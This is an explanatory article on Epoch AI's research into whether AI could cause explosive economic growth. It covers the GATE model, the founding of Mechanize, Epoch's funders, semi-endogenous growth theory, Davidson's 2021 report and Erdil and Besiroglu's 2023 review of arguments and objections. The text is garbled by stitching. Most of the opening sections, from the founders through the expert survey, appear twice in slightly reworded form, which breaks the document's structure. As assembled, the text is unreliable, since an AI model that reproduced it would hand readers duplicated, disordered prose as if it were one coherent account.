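# Epoch AI's economic research on explosive growth from AI

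## Who built Epoch AI's economic models, and the question they asked

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that gathers data on artificial intelligence, such as the amount of computation used to train each large model, and uses the data to forecast how the technology will develop. Between 2023 and 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and colleagues there studied whether gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, would grow about ten times as fast as it does today if AI could do the work that people now do. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2023. In March 2025 the team released a simulation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), in which users can vary the assumptions about AI and see the resulting growth.

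### The founders and the economics team

Epoch AI grew out of a spare-time project. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, describes how Jaime Sevilla, then a doctoral student in Aberdeen, and Pablo Villalobos went through hundreds of papers to record how much computation and data had gone into notable AI systems. Sevilla asked for volunteers, the group published its findings in early 2022, and they founded Epoch that April. In its founding announcement, Epoch named seven founders: Sevilla as director, Besiroglu as associate director, and Villalobos, Lennart Heim, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Erdil and Barnett worked there as researchers but were not founders.

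Sevilla told Henshall that he wanted to do for AI what the economist William Nordhaus had done for climate change. Nordhaus built integrated assessment models, which put the economy and the climate into one set of equations so that each affects the other. GATE is the same type of model, with AI in place of the climate.

Sevilla still runs the institute, and Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page now gives his title as chief executive. Besiroglu was in charge of the economics. Epoch AI advertised for a researcher on the economics of AI who would report to him, help build the integrated assessment model and write two to four major reports a year. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) lists each person's contributions in an appendix. Erdil started the project, built the prototype and had a central part in the theory. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, refined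 the economic model and wrote much of the technical exposition. Besiroglu coordinated the project. Ho calibrated the parameters and collected outside feedback, Barnett helped with the writing and the parameter settings, and Sevilla worked on both the engineering and the text. Roldán led the software work.

### The move to Mechanize

On April 17, 2025, four weeks after GATE came out, three of its six core contributors announced a company. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Mechanize, Inc*, said they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to help AI agents learn to do whole jobs, with the goal of fully automating the economy. They called the market "absurdly large" because workers earn around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. Their pitch also included a conclusion they had studied at Epoch, that explosive growth would likely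 follow from automating all labor. Barnett had already left Epoch, and Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay about another month, according to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*.

The reaction was angry. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Another critic quoted by Dyos saw the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of frontier AI systems. Others asked whether donors who gave money out of concern about AI risk had ended up funding the training of people who would speed up AI development.

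Besiroglu's published reply addressed the effect on workers but not the safety complaint. He said wages would rise because people would become more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot fill, and that where wages did fall, people would still have rents, dividends and government welfare. The claim about rising wages is hard to reconcile with the company's stated aim of full automation, which would leave no such roles. Whether people could rely on other income depends on who owns the capital and what governments choose to pay out. The founders argued more broadly that automating ordinary work would bring abundance, and that most of AI's value lay in this rather than in "geniuses in a data center".

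Sevilla replied, speaking for himself, that he had started Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance, he favored faster development. He worried little about a violent AI takeover, but he did worry about concentration of power and a gradual loss of human influence. He added that his staff held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him still relied on Epoch's work.

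This history is a reason to examine GATE's parameter choices closely, though it doesn't show that the models are wrong. GATE's builders made those choices shortly before three of them went into the automation business. They published each parameter's default value and permitted range, so anyone can change the values.

### Funders and present staff

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was helping to fund Epoch when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote the 2023 review. It first supported the institute in June 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* reproduces the text of a later $188,558 grant for "worldview investigations" about AI. The wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records further support in April 2023 and $4,132,488 over two years from February 2025.

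Open Philanthropy also published the review's starting point, a 2021 report by its researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson advised Epoch when it was founded. In early 2025 Epoch left its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, to become an independent nonprofit. In January 2026 it named Davidson as one of four board members, alongside Sevilla, María de la Lama and Ajeya Cotra, another author of Open Philanthropy forecasts (Epoch AI, 2026). Because of these close ties, agreement between Davidson and the Epoch team should not count as two independent findings. Epoch's income no longer comes only from philanthropy. In 2025 it raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators, and its paying clients included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

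Most of today's economics group is new. Phil Trammell is a senior researcher, according to Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page, and a research scholar at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, introduced Trammell on his podcast in June 2026 as Epoch's Head of Economics. Ho, now a senior researcher, is the member who worked on GATE. Isabel Juniewicz came from Open Philanthropy and the research group Forethought, and Epoch AI's *Isabel Juniewicz* page lists studies of chip sales, data center spending and smuggling. Daniel Carey, the fourth member, works on the economics of transformative AI. All four wrote an August 2026 report on how US growth statistics miss much of Nvidia's income, a sign of how far the group has turned toward measurement.

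David Roodman, whose long-run growth curve comes up below, has a less clear affiliation. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page lists him as a co-author of a September 2026 report on the falling price of AI performance, but that doesn't establish that he was on Epoch's staff. Coefficient Giving's *David Roodman* page listed him as a senior advisor there early that year.

### What counts as explosive growth

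Explosive growth means growth about ten times today's rate. The working definition is a year in which gross world product exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Using the previous peak excludes recoveries. If a war cut world output by a quarter and output recovered within a year, growth that year would be 33%, but the world would be no richer than before the war.

At 3% a year, roughly the current rate, the economy doubles in about 23 years and grows tenfold in nearly 80. At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years and grows tenfold in under nine.

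### How growth models work

Economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings), $L$ is labor, and $A$ is total factor productivity (TFP), meaning how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. Better technology raises $A$. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how strongly output responds to capital. At 0.35, the default in *GATE*, doubling the machines while everything else stays fixed raises output by only about 27%, because the same workers have to run twice the equipment.

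Capital is an accumulable input, meaning its stock rises when people reinvest output. If they reinvest a share $s$ of output each year and a fraction $\delta$ of the stock wears out, capital changes by $sY - \delta K$. Wear grows in proportion to the stock, but output grows more slowly, so investment eventually only replaces what wears out. Lasting growth must then come from more workers or better technology. Human labor isn't accumulable, because people can't reinvest output to get more workers as they can to get more machines.

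Suppose AI can do everything workers do. Investors can then build AI workers as they build machines, so both belong to a single stock, $X$, that grows through investment. Doubling $X$ doubles output, so $Y = AX$, and the stock grows at the rate $sA - \delta$. A one-time improvement in technology, $A$, therefore raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in the ordinary economy it raises the level of output and growth then settles back. If technology keeps improving, growth keeps accelerating. The combination of reinvestable labor, reinvestable capital and technology that improves with research spending has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. This is because a new design costs the same to invent whether one factory uses it or a thousand.

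How fast technology improves is a separate matter. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research drives productivity but new ideas get harder to find. One way to write it is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

with $R$ for research effort, $\dot A/A$ for the growth rate of TFP and positive constants $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The term $A^{-\beta}$ is the difficulty: the more people already know, the less a given effort adds. For productivity to grow steadily, research effort has to grow steadily too, and the two rates stand in the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. If that ratio were one half, research effort would have to grow 4% a year to keep productivity growing at 2%. With a constant number of researchers growth would fade toward zero.

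So far we have treated all labor as a single input. Real work consists of many tasks, and it matters a great deal how easily more of one makes up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures this as the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. Modelers often use the substitution parameter $\rho = (\sigma-1)/\sigma$ instead. When $\rho$ is below zero, the tasks complement each other, and the lower it is, the more the scarcest task limits total output.

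In an example from *GATE*, labor is spread evenly over all tasks, $\rho = -0.5$, and AI supplies unlimited labor for a third of the tasks. Output rises to 2.25 times its initial level and stops there, because the remaining two thirds limit it. In general, the ceiling is $(1-f)^{1/\rho}$, where $f$ is the automated share. At the model's default $\rho$ of $-0.65$, automating a third of tasks gives a ceiling of about 1.9 times initial output, and automating nine tenths gives about 35 times. Only full automation removes the ceiling. This drag, from tasks whose productivity stays flat while that of others rises, is called the Baumol effect. Much of the dispute over explosive growth is about its size.

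Erdil and colleagues based that default roughly on a published range of 0.45 to 0.87 for $\sigma$, choosing a value near the middle of the corresponding range for $\rho$ (the exact midpoint is closer to $-0.69$). The published range comes from a meta-analysis of substitution between capital and labor in the US economy. Substitution between labor tasks could be quite different.

### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

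Davidson (2021) wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* to test a forecast by his colleague Cotra. She had defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product grow by 20–30% a year, and had put its chance of arriving by 2100 at about 80%. Davidson wanted to see whether economics gave strong grounds to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century, in which case her estimate had to be wrong.

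Income per person in the richest economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. But over the past 10,000 years, the world economy's growth has accelerated enormously. On the figures Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If this pattern is naively extrapolated, growth would reach 30% a year in a few decades.

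Roodman fitted a curve to this history in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

$$\frac{\dot Y}{Y} = a\,Y^{b} = \frac{1}{b\,(T-t)}$$

For positive $b$, the growth rate varies inversely with the time left until a date $T$, when output becomes infinite. His fit put that date at 2047. Nobody takes the infinity literally, and recent growth has already fallen below the curve. A curve of this shape that passed 0.3% in 1400 should have reached roughly 7% by 2021, but the true rate that year was about 3%.

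Davidson's explanation is that growth stopped accelerating because people stopped turning extra output into extra people. For most of history, a richer harvest meant more surviving children and so more potential inventors, whose ideas raised later harvests. Labor could in effect be accumulated, like capital and technology, and the three together had increasing returns. Around 1880, the richest countries went through the demographic transition, in which families had fewer children as they grew wealthier, so higher output no longer led to a larger population. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, so growth settled at a pace where a growing number of researchers offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

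The report makes three arguments. The first is that AI could restore the feedback loop, with output spent on AI systems instead of on feeding children. The second is that models built to explain the steady growth of recent times also tend to produce explosive growth once capital substitutes very well for labor. The third, which doesn't depend on theory, is that growth rates have risen a great deal before, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise.

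Economists who have made forecasts to 2100 disagree. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert gave at least 90% odds that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. He discounts the survey somewhat, I think fairly, because the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, saw growth data only for 1900–2000, and were not asked about AI or unlikely extremes.

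## Who built Epoch AI's economic models, and the question they asked

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that gathers data on artificial intelligence, such as the amount of computation used to train each large model, and uses the data to forecast where the technology is heading. Between 2023 and 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and colleagues at Epoch studied what would happen to the world economy if AI could do the work that people now do. They asked whether gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, would then grow about ten times as fast as it does today. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2023. In March 2025 the team released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), a simulation in which users can vary the assumptions about AI and see how growth changes.

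### The founders and the economics team

Epoch grew out of a spare-time project. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, describes how Jaime Sevilla, then a doctoral student in Aberdeen, and Pablo Villalobos went through hundreds of papers to record how much computation and data had gone into notable AI systems. Sevilla called for volunteers, and the group published its findings in early 2022 and founded Epoch that April. Epoch AI's founding announcement lists seven founders: Sevilla as director, Besiroglu as associate director, and Villalobos, Lennart Heim, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Erdil and Barnett worked there as researchers but were not founders.

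Sevilla told Henshall that he wanted to do for AI what the economist William Nordhaus had done for climate change. Nordhaus built integrated assessment models, which put the economy and the climate into one set of equations so that each affects the other. GATE is the same type of model, but it combines the economy with AI instead of the climate.

Sevilla still runs the institute, and Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page now gives his title as chief executive. Besiroglu was in charge of the economics. Epoch AI advertised for a researcher on the economics of AI who would report to him, help build the integrated assessment model and write two to four major reports a year. An appendix to *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) lists who did what on that model. Erdil started the project, built the prototype and had a central part in the theory. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the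 University of Edinburgh, refined the economic model and did much of the technical exposition. Besiroglu coordinated the work, and Roldán led the software development. Ho calibrated the parameters and collected outside feedback, Barnett helped with the writing and the parameter settings, and Sevilla worked on both the engineering and the text.

### The move to Mechanize

On April 17, 2025, four weeks after GATE came out, three of its six core contributors announced a company. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI agents could learn to do whole jobs, with the goal of fully automating the economy. They called the market "absurdly large" because workers earn around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. Their pitch also included a conclusion they had been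 studying at Epoch, that automating all labor would likely lead to explosive growth. Barnett had already left Epoch, and Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay about another month, according to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*.

The reaction was angry. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor and said his plan was the opposite of keeping the world safe. Another critic whom Dyos quotes took the news as almost confirming that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of frontier systems. Others asked whether donors worried about AI risk had ended up funding people who would speed up AI development.

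Besiroglu's published reply addressed the effect on workers but not the safety complaint. He said wages would rise because people would become more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot fill, and that where wages did fall, people would still have rents, dividends and government welfare. His claim about rising wages is hard to reconcile with the company's stated aim, since full automation would leave no such roles. Whether people could rely on other income depends on who owns the capital and what governments choose to pay out. More broadly, the founders held that automating ordinary work would bring abundance, and that most of AI's value would come from this rather than from "geniuses in a data center".

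Speaking for himself, Sevilla replied that he had started Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance, he favored faster AI development. He worried about concentration of power and a gradual loss of human influence, but little about a violent takeover by AI. He added that his staff held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him still relied on Epoch's work.

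GATE's builders set its parameters shortly before three of them went into the automation business. That is a reason to examine those choices closely, though it doesn't show that the models are wrong. The builders published a default value and a range for each parameter, so anyone can try other values.

### Funders and present staff

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had helped fund Epoch since June 2022 and was still doing so when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote the 2023 review. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* reproduces the text of a later grant of $188,558 for "worldview investigations" about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI General Support (2025)* lists further support in April 2023 and $4,132,488 over two years from February 2025.

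Open Philanthropy also published the review's starting point, a 2021 report by its researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson advised Epoch from early on. In early 2025 Epoch left its fiscal sponsor to become an independent nonprofit, and the following January Epoch AI (2026) named Davidson as one of four board members, alongside Sevilla, María de la Lama and Ajeya Cotra, who also wrote forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Given these ties, agreement between Davidson and the Epoch team should not count as two independent findings. Epoch also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 it raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators and spent $5 million.

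The economics group today is mostly new, though Ho, now a senior researcher, worked on GATE. Phil Trammell is a senior researcher, according to Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page, and also a research scholar at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, introduced Trammell as Epoch's Head of Economics on his podcast in June 2026. Isabel Juniewicz came from Open Philanthropy and the research group Forethought, and Epoch AI's *Isabel Juniewicz* page lists studies of chip sales, data center spending and smuggling. Daniel Carey, a researcher, works on the economics of transformative AI. In August 2026, Ho, Trammell, Juniewicz and Carey published a report on how US growth statistics miss much of Nvidia's income, which suggests how far the group has turned toward measurement.

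It's unclear whether David Roodman, whose long-run growth curve is discussed below, is on Epoch AI's staff. Epoch's *Economic impact of AI* page credits him as co-author of a September 2026 report on the falling price of AI performance, but Coefficient Giving's *David Roodman* page listed him as a senior advisor there early that year.

### What counts as explosive growth

Explosive growth means growth about ten times today's rate. The working definition is a year in which gross world product exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Using the previous peak excludes recoveries. If a war cut world output by a quarter and output recovered within a year, growth that year would be 33%, but the world would be no richer than before the war.

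The economy grows at roughly 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years and grows tenfold in nearly 80. At 30% a year, it would double in about 2.6 years and grow tenfold in under nine.

### How growth models work

Economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings), $L$ is labor, and $A$ is total factor productivity (TFP), meaning how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. Better technology raises $A$. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how strongly output responds to capital. At 0.35, the default in *GATE*, doubling the machines while everything else stays fixed raises output by only about 27%, because the same workers have to run twice the equipment.

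Capital is an accumulable input, meaning its stock $K$ rises when people reinvest output $Y$. If they reinvest a share $s$ each year and a fraction $\delta$ of the stock wears out, capital changes by $sY - \delta K$. Wear grows in proportion to the stock, but output grows more slowly, so investment eventually only replaces what wears out. Lasting growth must then come from more workers or better technology. Human labor isn't accumulable, because people can't reinvest output to produce more workers as they can with machines.

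Suppose AI can do everything workers do. Investors can then build AI workers as they build machines, and both go into one accumulable stock, $X$. Doubling $X$ doubles output, so $Y = AX$, and the stock grows at the rate $sA - \delta$. A one-time improvement in technology permanently raises this growth rate, whereas in the ordinary economy it raises the level of output and growth then settles back. If technology keeps improving, growth keeps accelerating. An economy that can reinvest in labor, capital and technology together has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output, because a new design costs the same to invent whether one factory uses it or a thousand.

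How fast technology improves is a separate matter. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research drives productivity but new ideas get harder to find. One way to write it is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

with $R$ for research effort, $\dot A/A$ for the growth rate of TFP, and positive constants $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The term $A^{-\beta}$ is the difficulty: the more people already know, the less a given effort adds. For productivity to grow steadily, research effort has to grow steadily too, and productivity growth is then $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth of effort. If that ratio were one half, research effort would have to grow 4% a year to keep productivity growing at 2%. With a constant number of researchers growth would fade toward zero.

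So far we have treated labor as a single input. Real work consists of many tasks, and much depends on how easily more of one can make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Modelers often use the substitution parameter $\rho = (\sigma-1)/\sigma$ instead. When $\rho$ is below zero, the tasks complement each other, and the lower it is, the more the scarcest task limits total output.

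*GATE* gives an example in which labor is spread evenly over all tasks, $\rho = -0.5$, and AI supplies unlimited labor for a third of the tasks. Output rises to 2.25 times its original level and stops, because the remaining two thirds limit it. In general, the ceiling is $(1-f)^{1/\rho}$, where $f$ is the automated share. At the model's default $\rho$ of $-0.65$, automating a third of tasks gives a ceiling of about 1.9 times, and automating nine tenths gives about 35 times. Only full automation removes the ceiling. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which tasks with stagnant productivity hold back growth as productivity rises elsewhere. Much of the dispute over explosive growth is about the size of this effect.

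That default is a rough estimate. Erdil and colleagues took a published range of 0.45 to 0.87 for $\sigma$ and chose a value near the middle of the corresponding range for $\rho$ (the exact midpoint is closer to $-0.69$). The published range comes from a meta-analysis of substitution between capital and labor in the US economy. Substitution between labor tasks could be quite different.

### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

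Davidson wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) to check whether economics gave strong grounds to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century. If it did, his colleague Cotra's estimate of an about 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 had to be far too high, because she defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product (GWP) grow by roughly 20–30% a year.

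Income per person in the richest economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. Over the past 10,000 years, however, world growth has accelerated. On the figures Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Naively extrapolating this pattern gives 30% annual growth a few decades from now.

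Roodman fitted a curve to this history in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

$$\frac{\dot Y}{Y} = a\,Y^{b} = \frac{1}{b\,(T-t)}$$

When $b$ is positive, the growth rate varies inversely with the time left until a date $T$, when output becomes infinite. His fit put that date at 2047. Infinite output is impossible, and recent growth has already fallen below the curve. On a curve of this shape, a growth rate of 0.3% in 1400 should have risen to roughly 7% by 2021, but the actual trend was about 3%.

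Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to a larger population. For most of history, bigger harvests supported more people, including more potential inventors, whose ideas raised later harvests. Labor could in effect accumulate, like capital and technology, and the three together had increasing returns. The demographic transition broke the link between output and population around 1880, when families began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, so growth settled at a pace where a growing number of researchers offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

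Davidson's report makes three arguments. The first is that AI could restore the feedback loop between output and invention, if output paid for AI systems that did the inventing. The second is that models built to explain the steady growth of recent times also tend to produce explosive growth once capital substitutes very well for labor. The third, which doesn't depend on theory, is that the growth rate has risen a great deal before, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise.

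The experts in the most comprehensive survey he could find were far more cautious. All of them thought there was a 90% chance that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, saw growth data only for 1900–2000, and were not asked about AI or unlikely extremes.

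Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. For 80 years, the number of researchers has had to grow exponentially just to keep income growth constant. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will grow more slowly too, unless machines can do their work.

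## The 2023 review: three arguments for explosive growth and nine objections

Davidson had shown that explosive growth was hard to rule out. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) tried to quantify the conditions for it, such as how cheap AI workers would have to be and how long automation could take before growth fell short of 30% a year. The paper, which they revised in July 2024, sets out three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They say they searched harder for objections than for supporting arguments, but also that they became more sympathetic to explosive growth while writing it and dealt with some objections briefly.

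### Increasing returns to scale

If AI can do all the work people do, including research, output is

$$Y = A K^{\beta}$$

where $K$ covers both machines and AI workers, and $\beta$ now measures how strongly output responds to them. TFP, $A$, follows the semi-endogenous research equation given earlier, with $\phi$ in place of that equation's $\beta$. Growth accelerates if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

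To see why, suppose capital and research spending both grow by 10% a year. In the long run, TFP grows by $\lambda/\phi$ times 10%, and capital adds $\beta$ times 10%. If the sum is more than 10%, output outgrows the spending that produced it, so spending can grow faster in the next round. If the sum is less, growth slows with each round.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated $\lambda/\phi$ at about 0.32 for the US economy in 2020, which puts the threshold for $\beta$ at 0.68. Economists usually expect $\beta$ to be near 1, because a second copy of every factory and its workforce should produce as much as the first. That is well above the threshold, but the 0.32 estimate is shaky. In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu said that it rests on effectively three data points, because the productivity series are short and strongly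 correlated. He still found this the most persuasive of the three arguments, because the same model explains both the long acceleration of growth and its end.

### A fast-growing digital workforce

The second argument assumes that technology stands still. Investors put a share $s$ of output into machines and digital workers, where a digital worker is the amount of running AI that does one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu fit a production function to US output, employment and capital in 2019, with labor's exponent at 0.7. If each digital worker costs $\bar c$ dollars, growth passes 30% a year when

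$$\bar c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

To estimate the cost, they start from a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Buying that much computing power in Nvidia H100 chips costs about $15,000 per worker. Growth is then about 1.5 times the saving rate, so saving 20% of output is enough for 30% growth, and Western countries have often saved that much.

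At Carlsmith's higher-end estimate of $10^{16}$ operations per second, a digital worker would cost $150,000, and an economy saving 20% of its output would grow by only about 6% a year. It would have to invest its entire output to grow by 30% a year.

The calculation also leaves out equipment wear and investment delays. The authors note that if equipment wears out at 30% a year, the required saving rate doubles to 0.4, which some East Asian countries have reached. Their cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years, so 0.4 looks like the better starting figure. A lag of a little over three years between saving and finished investment cuts 30% growth to about 18.5%, although the authors conclude in an appendix that the lag's effect "can be safely ignored". With both wear and the lag in their equations, the required saving rate is about 0.8.

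The argument could still hold if hardware prices keep falling. The cost of computation was halving roughly every 2.5 years, and at that pace the required saving rate would fall back to 0.2 in about seven years. If the brain estimate were ten times higher, a little over eight years of falling prices would offset the difference. But a surge in demand could raise chip prices, and the cost estimate excludes robots, which cost around $100,000 each for a job like spot welding.

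Another objection concerns who would consume the extra output. Doubling the human population might double output without making anyone richer, but the review doesn't count digital workers' consumption toward GWP, so growth from adding them has to come from higher living standards for humans. The review responds that raising everyone to the standard of their country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology. It concedes that explosive growth becomes much harder to reach this way if AI can't speed up research.

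### One-off gains from partial automation

Even if some tasks stay with humans forever, automating the rest could raise output enormously, and if it happened quickly the growth rate would pass 30% for a while. Let $f$ now stand for the share of tasks that AI does *not* take over, and suppose AI supplies unlimited input to all the others. If workers stay where they are, output rises at most by a factor of $f^{1/\rho}$, as in the *GATE* example. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets $1/f$ times as much labor, and the ceiling becomes

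$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

If a tenth of tasks remain unautomated and $\rho = -1$, output can rise up to 100-fold if displaced workers move to those tasks, but only 10-fold if they don't. For growth to exceed 30% a year, a 100-fold rise spread evenly would have to take less than about 17.5 years, and a 10-fold rise less than about nine. The prospect of explosive growth therefore depends heavily on whether displaced workers can do the remaining jobs.

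| Share of tasks left to humans | $\rho=-0.4$ | $\rho=-1$ | $\rho=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000× | 400× | 89× |
| 10% | 3,200× | 100× | 32× |
| 25% | 128× | 16× | 8× |

Erdil and Besiroglu trusted this argument least. Its assumption of unlimited input is generous. If AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation raises output tenfold. They estimated that all the computing hardware then in the world could run at most 100 million digital workers, fewer than the US labor force. They also had no good evidence about $f$.

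### Regulation

The authors judge how likely each objection is to block explosive growth, using a scale defined in an appendix. They rate regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, alignment difficulties and mismeasured GDP as "unlikely" (10–33%) to do so. They rate harder research, a preference for human-made goods, the record of past technologies and physical limits as "very unlikely" (1–10%).

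Regulators have an obvious target, because advanced AI needs huge data centers and chips that very few companies can make. Governments could cap the size of training runs, bar AI from working unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or interpret intellectual property law so strictly that developers lose their training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think caps on training runs could hold for some time. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance. In computer vision, the amount needed halves every 9 months by one estimate and every 16 months by another. Governments would therefore have to monitor ever smaller data centers around the world for decades to keep a cap effective.

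They also doubt that governments would want to restrict AI. They expect AI controls to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been patchy and hasn't stopped proliferation, than like the rules that held back nuclear power. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that about 5% of world income goes to energy and 65–70% to labor, so forgoing AI would cost far more than forgoing cheap nuclear electricity.

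The review's historical example is Britain, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This shows that technology is hard to contain, but it is weak evidence about whether governments can restrain the domestic use of a technology they fear. Britain was trying to keep the gains from its machines to itself, and never tried to stop its own factories from using them.

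If regulation did succeed, Besiroglu thought it would most likely be through an early ban on large training runs, before AI had demonstrated its economic value. Otherwise he expected a delay of perhaps several years. *GATE* leaves regulation out, so its growth paths don't reflect this risk.

### Scarce inputs

If AI removes the shortage of labor, something else may limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu begin with a base rate. Growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck, human population growth, has appeared in that time. From this, they use a rule of thumb for rare events to estimate a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. That estimate is very rough because it is based on only one past event.

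The 2023 review lowers its estimate of how likely physical limits are to prevent explosive growth after looking at energy and land. It estimates that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use, and that built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. Assuming no gains in efficiency, it finds room for output to rise about 100-fold, and says this permits explosive growth if the transition takes 20 years or less. However, a 100-fold rise spread evenly over 20 years is only about 26% a year. These totals also don't show how fast anyone could build the power plants.

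On the speed of construction, the review cites China, where output grew by around 10% a year for long periods and 15% in the best years. Explosive growth would require twice that best rate, with AI helping to build. Besiroglu added that production of data center chips had at least doubled every year for several years. But a single industry can expand that fast by drawing capital and workers from the rest of the economy, which the whole economy can't do.

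### Slow automation

Growth could stay below 30% a year if some tasks, such as those that need dexterous robots, took far more computation or data to automate than others. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years, for example, is only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the largest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation is about ten orders of magnitude of training computation. They expect the industry to cross it in 30–40 years at the slowest. A 10,000-fold rise over 35 years is almost exactly 30% a year, which leaves little margin.

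Their other answer is that growth rises most when the last tasks are automated. If AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year and $\rho = -1$, the formula for partial automation gives growth of about 2% in the first year and 4% at the halfway point. Growth is 23% when a tenth of tasks remain, and it passes 30% in year 93. So even a century of steady automation could end in explosive growth, as long as AI reaches the last few percent of tasks.

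Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, thought that condition was unlikely to hold. *The Great Inflection*, his written debate with Besiroglu from June 2023, starts from the fact that machines took over dock work, assembly lines and calculation while US growth stayed near 2%. Clancy explains this with a model in which machines take over 1% of research tasks a year. This frees workers for the remaining tasks, but each of those gets 1% harder, so the two effects cancel out. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small piece of production and required costly reorganization, whereas a general AI system could take over many tasks at once.

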